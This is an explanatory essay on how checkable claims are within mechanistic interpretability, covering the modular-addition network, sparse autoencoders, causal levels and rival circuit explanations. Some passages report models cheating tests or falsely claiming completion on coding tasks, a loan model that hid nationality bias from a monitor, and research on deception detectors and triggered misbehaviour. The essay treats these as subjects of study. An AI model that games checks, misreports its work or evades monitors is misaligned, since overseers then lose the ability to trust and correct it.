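# How checkability varies within a single AI alignment agenda

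## Alignment agendas, their claims, and what it means to check one

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Its research falls into agendas, each with a shared method and a shared account of how that method would make AI safe. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal computations of neural networks, in the hope that understanding how a model produces its behaviour will help people predict and correct that behaviour. In debate, another agenda, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each agenda contains many separate claims, and some are far easier to test than others. This matters when comparing agendas, because some rankings give each one a single score for how easy its results are to evaluate.

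Two claims from mechanistic interpretability sit near opposite ends of the range of checkability. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to add two numbers modulo 113. The count restarts from zero at 113, like the hours on a clock, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. They claimed that the network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the rotations and gets the answer from the final position. There are only 12,769 possible inputs (113 × 113), so they could run the network on every one. Performance fell to chance when they erased the few wave frequencies on which the claimed method relies, and improved slightly when they erased all the others.

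The other claim is that researchers have found every feature of a large language model. A feature is, roughly, the model's internal representation of a concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, using a learned list with room for 34 million of them. They called the resulting set incomplete and said they lacked rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes. Confirming completeness would require an independent list of the model's features for comparison, and no such list exists. The agenda's larger ambition still points towards completeness. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the promise of mechanistic interpretability as fully uncovering the computations of neural networks, and lists the lack of accepted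 metrics for completeness among the field's problems.

### Activations, features, circuits and ablation

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. For every input, each unit in the network produces a number, called its activation. A list of 128 activations can also be treated as a point in a 128-dimensional space, so researchers can talk about directions in that space as well as single units.

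Directions became important because single neurons proved hard to interpret, as many respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, often a direction, that meets two conditions: its activity predicts that a concept is present, and it causally affects how the model expresses that concept. Templeton and colleagues tested both conditions on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They checked whether the bridge was reliably present in the text when the feature was active, and whether changing the feature's activity changed the model's output in a relevant way.

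A feature that passes both tests may still capture only part of how a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but nobody has shown that this direction is the only one, and the model may also represent refusal in other ways in other layers.

Templeton and colleagues found their features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries. About 65 per cent of them never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves about 12 million in use. All the features came from one layer in the middle of the model.

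A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to some researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. In the adding network the circuit has three steps:

1. The input layer converts the two numbers, *a* and *b*, into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies. Each frequency has the form *w* = 2π*k*/113, with *k* a whole number.
2. The middle layers combine these by the trigonometric identities taught in school, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
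3. The output layer computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every candidate answer *c* and adds up the results over the frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum when *c* is the right answer. The waves for the different frequencies reinforce one another at that value and tend to cancel at others. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five frequencies this way.

Researchers test such an account by ablation, which means removing a component's activity, or replacing it with something else, and seeing what changes in the output. They can remove parts of the circuit to see whether the network needs them, or remove everything else to see whether the circuit is enough by itself. Nanda and colleagues did both. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output significantly raised the loss (the measure of error that training drives down), while removing every component outside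 the five cut the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with the simple formulas that their account supplied. Loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. They left the other 79 neurons as they were, so even this account, which is about as complete as any in the field, does not give a simple formula for every part.

Conclusions from ablations also depend on easily overlooked choices, such as which metric to use. The adding network has a bypass that carries information around one of its layers. Setting the bypass to zero nearly quadrupled the loss, and setting it to its average value tripled the loss, but accuracy stayed the same in both cases. Nanda and colleagues concluded that they could ignore the bypass, which is reasonable because the loss was tiny to begin with. Someone who cared only about loss might have concluded from the same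 experiment that the bypass matters.

### Claims and checkability

A claim is a statement, true or false, that someone offers as a result or relies on as a premise. Scope is part of a claim, so saying that one network adds by rotation is different from saying that every network trained on modular addition uses the same method. The broader claim appears to be false. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers learn one of two algorithms for the task, one resembling the way people read a clock and one much less familiar. Evidence for the narrow claim does not establish the broad one, although a loose summary can easily confuse the two.

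Checkability is how reliably, and with how much effort, competent people can find out whether a claim is true. It is distinct from truth. The claim that the adding network could do without one of its five frequencies is false but highly checkable, since a single ablation refutes it. Conversely, a claim that some future dictionary contains every feature of a model might be true, but nobody could confirm it with present methods.

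The claims that are easiest to check are not necessarily the most important. How a toy network adds modulo 113 matters to AI safety only as a demonstration that the method can work. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a model lacks some capability among the purposes for which mechanistic analysis is most needed, because tests of behaviour can only confirm that a capability is present. But a claim of absence is only as good as the search behind it, and it is hard to establish that the search was complete. A similar problem arises with single features. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and showed that manipulating them changes what the model writes. They also warned against reading much into this, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Researchers can test fairly well whether a feature responds to text about deception,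 but a positive result does not settle whether the model is deceiving its users, which matters a good deal more.

The effort a check takes is only part of the definition of checkability, since a laborious check can be good and an easy one weak. The analysis of the adding network took a great deal of manual effort, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, but it produced an account that other people can test. Templeton and colleagues had no gold-standard way to assess a dictionary, so they relied on the quantity that training minimises, which a computer produces automatically. They found it a useful proxy but had little confidence that it was the best one. The distinction matters most when someone proposes to put more resources into checking. Extra labour may well produce a reliable answer for a somewhat larger toy network, but there is at present no procedure for checking the claim that a dictionary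 is complete, even with more resources.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. The distinction comes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

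People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Most can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down the rule they apply. Bowkis and colleagues focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Systematic flaws are hard to detect because experts can share them. Disagreement would show that the question is open, but agreement on a mistake looks the same as knowledge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

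Checking a claim is a task, so the same distinction applies to claims. Recomputing the adding network's loss after an ablation is crisp. Judging whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge is fuzzy but easy. Judging what several million features show about their model's safety is fuzzy, and there is little reason to trust anyone's unaided judgement on it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has more of these difficult tasks than research into making AI more capable. A team that wants a better model can train it, score it on a benchmark and adjust. The corresponding test in alignment would be to deploy a powerful system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does, which nobody can do safely. Researchers have to use proxies instead, such as evaluations of honesty, readings of a model's activations, or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the proxy reveals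 about what they care about. That judgement is nearly always fuzzy. Work that looks crisp also involves fuzzy judgement. In automated red teaming, where one AI system attacks another to expose its failures, the attacking system has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what happens.

Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples from the history of science. They do not measure what share of alignment research is hard to supervise, and a few famous errors in physics are not enough to estimate it. They do establish the weaker but still uncomfortable conclusion that the share could be large without anyone noticing.

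### Why checkability has become a practical question

The difference between easily checked and barely checkable claims long mattered mostly to reviewers and funders. It has become more pressing because AI agents now do some of the research. This was still a plan in 2023, when Leike, in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), described AI systems taking over alignment research one type of task at a time. He thought that getting a lot out of them would mean automating 99 or 99.9 per cent of tasks. That would leave little room for people to keep all the fuzzy work for themselves. By 2026, according to Bowkis and colleagues, agents were already optimising against alignment metrics, generating evaluation environments and monitoring other models' outputs, while people still set the targets and put together the overall case that a system is safe.

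Weak checks can let more errors through even when nobody deliberately exploits them, because human researchers also make mistakes. Suppose an agenda produces 200 results, half subject to a check that catches nine errors in ten and half to a check that catches one in ten. If each half contains ten wrong results, one error survives in the first half and nine in the second.

Training can make an agent's errors harder to catch. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which is a poor guide to correctness on hard-to-supervise tasks. An agent trained this way learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice but has no comparable incentive to avoid the rest, so its remaining mistakes collect where the checking is weakest. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for something similar in coding. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic's Claude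 Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29 per cent of samples. These are extreme cases, and the developers could count them because they knew that the tasks were impossible. The figures are good evidence that models will exploit a gap between passing a check and doing the work, but much weaker evidence about how many errors go unnoticed in alignment research, where usually no one knows the right answer beforehand.

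Leike has been more hopeful. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argued that checking work is easier than producing it, and that this holds for academic research, including alignment research. He is probably right about proofs and code. But his claim covers a whole field, and Bowkis and colleagues describe a difficulty with particular tasks within it, such as deciding whether an experiment on a weak model has any bearing on a stronger one. An agenda can contain both work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check, sometimes in the same paper.

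In most sciences, an error that slips past reviewers comes to light later, when someone builds on the result and it fails. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will reliably happen in alignment. If the error makes a dangerous system look safe, developers may deploy the system before later work exposes the mistake.

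## What makes one claim harder to check than another

How hard a claim is to check depends largely on five properties: whether anyone has the right answer to compare it with, whether it is about some cases, all cases or none, what kind of causal statement it makes, whether the evidence rules out all but one explanation, and whether it concerns the system that researchers tested or a later, stronger one. A claim can be easy to check in most of these respects and very hard in one.

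### Ground truth

A claim has ground truth when someone knows the right answer for at least a sample of cases without relying on the method under test. Suppose researchers say that a probe (a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input) can classify film reviews as positive or negative. People can label a few thousand reviews by hand, then measure the probe's accuracy by counting how many it classifies correctly.

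In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a system's systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that the field lacks examples that people can confidently label deceptive or honest, which are needed to test a detector. Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a fictional scenario that encourages deceit, but the model may only be playing a part. A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe, so a statement that contradicts its answers elsewhere may still be honest.

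One example is a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of it made the decision from the summary. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording without any plan to conceal them. Until someone finds out which, the case can't be used to score a deception detector, because nobody knows whether the detector should flag it.

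### "Some", "all" and "none"

Claims also differ in how many cases they cover. One prompt that makes a model reveal a password proves that such prompts exist, and one dangerous request that the model answers refutes the claim that it refuses them all. But a thousand failed attempts to extract the password don't prove that no prompt can, because an untried prompt might still work.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper used this asymmetry to argue against defining scientific statements as those that observation can verify. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, since a unicorn missing from one place might be in another, and nobody can conclusively verify that all swans are white. A claim about "all" can be restated as a claim about "none", so claiming that researchers have found all of a model's features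 means claiming that none is missing. This is one reason feature coverage is so hard to check.

An exception arises when there are few enough cases to check them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on a well-known remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, points out that a programmer can prove a function correct by trying every input, if the set of inputs is finite. This is feasible for the small adding network but not for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

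A finite search can still show that a failure is rare. If a failure occurs on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 10,000 and *p* = 0.0003, that chance is about 5 per cent, so 10,000 prompts without a failure are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. It does not hold if attackers search for prompts that cause the failure, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

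"Some" claims can also be hard to check. Logically, one instance is enough to prove such a claim, but people must be able to recognise it as an instance. Proving that "some current model deceives strategically" would require one undisputed case, and Smith and colleagues say that undisputed cases are missing.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, known as the ladder of causation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) links the levels to seeing, doing and imagining. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives an everyday example of each. A doctor who asks what a symptom indicates about a disease is asking about association. Someone who asks whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is asking about an intervention. Someone who asks whether the aspirin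 stopped this particular headache is asking a counterfactual question, because the answer depends on what would have happened if they had not taken it. Evidence from one level does not in general settle a question on a higher one.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their running example. At the level of association, researchers collect prompts, record whether the model refuses, and test whether a layer's internal representation *h* predicts the outcome *y*, that is, whether *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*). If it does, they may say that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as the presence of violent words, that affects both this layer and the decision to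 refuse.

To reach the level of intervention, researchers replace *h* with a value they choose, *h*′, leave the rest of the computation alone, and measure how often the model refuses. They compare this rate, *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)), with the ordinary rate, where "do" means that the experimenter set the value. If the rates differ, they can say that intervening on *h* changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This does not show that they have found the only mechanism behind refusal, since the model may have other routes to the same behaviour, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

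A counterfactual question is about a single run. For example, if a model complied with a harmful request after a jailbreak, researchers might ask what change in its activations would have made it refuse. A justified answer supports a claim about that run only, and extending the claim to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the relevant variables interact.

The third level, counterfactuals, is demanding because changing an activation is only one of three steps. Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if its fifth layer had held the activation it produces for "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's method, researchers first infer from the actual run what else determined the outcome, then make the change, and then work out the result with those other factors held fixed. Activation patching, which copies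 an activation from one run into another, carries out the second step. According to Joshi and colleagues, it lacks the structural model that the other two need, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the rest. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, also states that counterfactuals require a structural model, whereas randomised trials can estimate the effects of interventions.

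The line is less sharp for a neural network than for a patient. A patient's headache can't be repeated under identical conditions, but researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt, with any randomness fixed and one activation changed. That seems to answer the narrow counterfactual about that activation. Joshi and colleagues treat the question of when patching amounts to counterfactual reasoning as open, and their own coding scheme puts patching for a single prompt on the third level. Claims about concepts are harder to check, because to say what would have happened if the model had not recognised the request as harmful, someone has to decide which activations would have changed and which would have stayed the same.

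Joshi and colleagues also compare what researchers hope to conclude from three common methods with what those methods support. In the second method, a language model describes what a feature responds to.

| Method | What researchers would like to conclude | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The learned features correspond to a unique set of concepts (counterfactual) | A sparse set of features reconstructs the training activations well (association) |
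| Automatic descriptions of features | The feature corresponds to the concept in its description (counterfactual) | The description predicts when the feature becomes active on new text (association) |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour (counterfactual) | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts (intervention) |

### How published claims compare with their methods

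Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 to find out how often a claim's wording goes beyond its evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the first round of coding with human oversight. It gave each claim two levels, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

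The count excludes one claim that rested on conceptual analysis. Of the other 185 claims, 86 were worded at the level their method supported, 76 were one level too strong and 23 were two levels too strong. Overall, 53.5 per cent were stronger than their evidence supported, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 63. A typical one-level gap was a patching experiment described as having found "the circuit". Two-level gaps typically came from probe studies which said that the model "encodes" whatever the probe could read.

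These figures depend heavily on how one reads a few common words. The coding ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". Many researchers also use "encodes" loosely, to mean only that a probe can decode something. Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers puts "encodes" at the level of association, two levels below where their codebook puts it. When they set aside 12 gaps that rested only on conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47.0 per cent. When seven language models repeated the coding with the same codebook, the share ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent. All seven assigned the same level to the method for 70 per cent of claims, but to the wording for only 34 per cent, so it is evidently easier to agree on what a method can show than on what a sentence asserts.

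Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One paper in their sample claims to fully reverse-engineer an algorithm, which is stronger than its methods strictly allow, yet several groups have independently replicated its findings. Assessing checkability therefore requires looking at the experiment behind a claim as well as its wording.

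### Whether one explanation remains

A claim can match the causal level of its evidence and still be only one of several explanations that fit. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not reveal which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. Identifiability therefore always depends on which tests someone has run or could run.

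The same problem arises in the mathematics of autoencoders. An autoencoder encodes an input *x* with one function, *r*, and decodes it with another, *q*. Training rewards it for making *q*(*r*(*x*)) close to *x*. If an invertible function scrambles the code and its inverse unscrambles it before decoding, the output and the reconstruction score stay the same, but the individual items in the code may mean something quite different. An item that stood for speech might now stand for a blend of speech and music. Sparse autoencoders add a penalty for using many items at once, which favours some codes over others, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse codes can still score about equally well.

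Interventions do not always solve the problem. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which calls on interpretability researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues. Patching the direction that appeared to represent a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it in the same subspace. Either result alone would have looked like a success, but together they show that the effect was not specific to one direction. Experiments on circuits have had the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several circuits that each reproduce a small network's behaviour perfectly.

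Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification". A validation score records what happened when researchers intervened, but researchers need a separate argument for why that result points to one mechanism rather than another. In ten papers that they picked for an audit, Lin and Liu found no section devoted to the assumptions behind such an argument. Eight of the ten relied, wholly or partly, on a validation score in place of the argument. Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had such a section, but their evidence for this is weak. It is hard to establish that no paper has one, and the two people who coded those papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section in the body of a paper would rarely show.

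### The system tested and its successors

The last property is whether a claim is about the system researchers tested or one they expect to exist later. "This probe detects lies in this model" is about a tested system, while "this method will detect lies in much more capable models" is about a future one. Researchers in causal inference use the term "transportability" for the conditions under which a finding from one setting holds in another.

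Findings often fail to carry over even within a single model. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on data unlike their training data. Researchers can look for such failures by trying more paraphrases and more data, but they can't run these tests on a system that nobody has built.

Smith and colleagues raise a problem with testing deception detectors on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. A detector might catch all of these models and still miss a more powerful system that had come to deceive strategically without anyone training it to. Smith and colleagues accept that there is some reason for hope, because methods trained on simple cases have often worked on more complex ones in other areas of machine learning. But they note that confirming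 this for deception would require examples of complex deception.

### A hard case: the model that misleads Alice

Smith and colleagues also discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers when the user is called Alice. The claim that the name "Alice" causes this model to answer a particular set of questions wrongly is easy to check in all five respects. People know the right answers, the questions are few, and the claim concerns the model as it stands. The claim is also about an intervention, changing the name, that anyone can carry out. If nothing else in the prompt changes, only the name can explain the difference in the answers.

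The claim becomes harder to check if we add a motive and claim that the model answers Alice wrongly *in order to deceive her*. The questions, answers, model and experiment stay the same, but the evidence now fits two explanations. The model may be trying to give Alice false beliefs, or it may have a trained reflex to produce a wrong answer whenever it sees her name. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely. Counting properties would make this claim look almost as checkable as the one without a motive, since four out of five are still easy, but changing the name and counting wrong answers can't show which explanation is right.

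The claim also lacks ground truth, since nobody has independent knowledge of the model's intentions. The five properties therefore overlap, but they are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Without labelled examples of intent, researchers cannot score a detector, but they may still be able to design an experiment for which the two explanations imply different results.

Smith and colleagues describe such an experiment for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit rather than an attempt to influence what the owner believes. For the model, researchers could state in the prompt that Alice will believe the opposite of whatever it tells her. A model answering by reflex would still give the wrong answer, but one that wanted to deceive her would have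 a reason to give the right one. One such test would not be decisive, because a wrong answer might only mean that the model failed to work out what Alice would conclude, and a right answer might only mean that the unusual prompt disrupted the reflex. Researchers would have to vary the prompt in several ways and see which explanation kept predicting the result.

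## Circuit claims in toy models, where the answer can be known

Claims about circuits are easiest to check in toy models, which are small networks trained on a single, exactly defined task. Researchers can run every possible input and know the right output for each. They can also read all the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and sometimes they know the algorithm beforehand because they built it in. Even so, two research groups have published conflicting explanations of which algorithm the same toy networks use, although they agreed on what the networks did and could read every weight.

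### The adding network, test by test

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of the adding network in several ways, and each test counts against a different alternative. The simplest alternative, that the network memorised its answers, cannot explain its performance, because they trained it on only 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

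Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network treated the 113 numbers as arbitrary labels rather than points on a circle, by breaking the input layer's weights down into waves. Arbitrary labels would have produced a mixture of all 56 possible frequencies, but only six had any appreciable size. Later layers made significant use of only five of those six, so a clear pattern in the weights does not by itself show that the network relies on it.

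Next they looked at the weights that turn the activity of the 512 neurons into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Ten weighted sums of the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce these weights with an error below 0.55 per cent. Across all inputs, sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) explain between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in these sums. The network has therefore already combined the two numbers by this stage, which counts against any account in which the neurons pass *a* and *b* forward separately.

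The network might still have been computing the answer in a second, undetected way. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten sums and discarded the rest of the neurons' activity, the loss halved, but it rose to 5.27 when they discarded the sums and kept the rest. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.73, so the remaining activity alone gave worse predictions than uniform guessing.

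The account also explained what happens during grokking, a pattern often seen in networks of this kind. The network fits its training examples quickly and then, much later, suddenly starts to get unseen examples right. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the network spent roughly its first 1,400 passes through the data memorising. The rotation circuit formed over the next 8,000, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. That loss dropped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. These findings are useful extra evidence for the account, because Nanda and colleagues had worked out the algorithm from the finished network and not from these earlier stages.

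The results are less consistent across networks. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar behaviour when they varied the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of training data. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator that learned to add from pictures. But some networks use the second algorithm that Zhong and colleagues found, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) links such differences to training settings. Researchers therefore still have to examine a particular network to know how it adds.

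### Networks with the answer built in

Nanda and colleagues had to work out their network's algorithm without a known answer to check their result against. A tool called Tracr avoids this problem by compiling a known program into a transformer's weights. The program is written in RASP, a small language designed to match the operations of a transformer. Researchers can then run a circuit-finding method on the compiled network and compare the result with the program.

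Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method may pass this test and still fail on an ordinary network. InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits, is meant to reduce this difference. Each network was trained to follow a chosen circuit, which makes its weights more like those of an ordinary model.

Both tools provide ground truth for testing methods, but they cannot show what algorithm a network has learned when nobody specified one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) points out that a compiled program contains whatever its author wrote, which may not be what a trained model does.

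### Explanations that shorten a proof

Compact proofs are a way to grade an explanation when nobody knows the answer in advance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running every input. A proof here is a calculation whose result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Running every input gives the exact figure but takes the longest. Declaring that accuracy is at least 0 per cent takes no work and is always correct, but is useless.

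A good explanation makes a better proof possible, because it identifies inputs that the network treats alike and parts that barely matter. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover. An ordinary ablation might replace an unexplained component with its average value, whereas a proof replaces it with the value that would hurt performance most. An incomplete explanation therefore leads to a weaker guarantee, a longer calculation or both.

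Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible sequences. In their explanation, the network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When they removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

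They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. The "cubic" strategy is named for the computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It works because a transformer of this kind that is right on certain simpler sequences, each containing at most three different numbers, must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them. The faster strategies don't check every one of these simpler sequences.

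| Proof strategy | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic, using part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Faster than cubic, using the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Such a proof would be very hard to write without knowing something true about the network. But the last two rows use the same explanation of the same networks, and one guarantee is twice the other. The difference comes from a technique for bounding a sum when one part varies much more than another. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that whoever wrote the proof did not find the right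 technique.

Gross and colleagues also checked whether more accurate explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. Some strategies treat the attention calculation as a single pattern that depends only on the size of each number. The closer a network came to that pattern, the higher its guarantee tended to be. Even in the clearest case, closeness to the pattern accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in guarantees between networks.

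*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. Compact proofs are therefore well suited to comparing rival explanations, such as the two published in 2023 for the same toy networks.

### Two explanations of the same networks

The dispute was about networks that learn to combine reorderings. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing one reordering after another always has the same effect as a single reordering. These 120 reorderings form what mathematicians call a group, as do the numbers from 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113. A network receives two reorderings and has to predict their combined effect. There are 14,400 possible pairs, so anyone can check every answer.

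Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with matrices. Each reordering *a* has a matrix ρ(*a*), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. On their account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer *c* by computing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes *c*. The trace is largest when *c* is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the adding network's algorithm is a special case of this one.

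Their evidence was the same kind as for the adding network. Two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the main network's output scores, and using only those two patterns cut the loss by 70 per cent. Ablating the components that were important according to the theory destroyed performance, and ablating the rest did no harm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses cosets, which are sets of reorderings that share a property, such as the 24 that move a particular object to a particular position. Each neuron receives one number from each of the two inputs. On this account, training tunes these numbers so that they cancel out if and only if the combined reordering belongs to the neuron's coset. The 25 pairings of an object with a position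 are together enough to identify the answer.

This account also had plenty of evidence behind it. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on reorderings of five objects and 100 on reorderings of six, and more than 99.2 per cent of the neurons showed at least some tendency to take similar values within a coset. They then intervened on the five-object networks:

- Swapping the weights for the left and right inputs cut average accuracy to 1 per cent.
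- Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut it to zero, but reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as the account predicts if all that matters is whether the two cancel.
- Each neuron normally outputs zero when its inputs add up to a negative number. When Stander and colleagues made it output the size of the sum instead, the loss fell. They argued that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this.

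They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted an account based on cosets equally well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each side had described something real. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had identified shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. In a typical case, the set contains five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Each neuron's weights depend on a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair.

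Weights built this way have the matrix structure that Chughtai and colleagues saw and are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues saw. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the weights connecting one input to one neuron have both properties, they must be built this way. The earlier accounts did not explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues treated the step that supposedly multiplies the matrices as a black box. Stander and colleagues said when a neuron's inputs cancel but did not specify its other values, and many choices of those values would make the network perform badly.

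The new account also explained why networks learn one kind of matrix far more often than another with the same dimensions, a puzzle left over from the first paper. The common kind needs at least five vectors, so a full circuit takes 25 neurons, while the rarer kind needs at least ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons.

### What settled the dispute

Wu and colleagues turned the new explanation and the coset explanation into compact proofs and applied them to 100 networks. The new explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4 per cent. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and zero for the other half. The new explanation took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for all 100 networks.

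The zeros may be due to the proof rather than the explanation. Wu and colleagues wrote the proof for the rival explanation themselves, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. Gross and colleagues found that a different proof technique can double a guarantee without any change to the explanation. The high guarantees are much better evidence, because a short calculation could hardly certify nearly all of a network's answers if the structure it relied on were absent.

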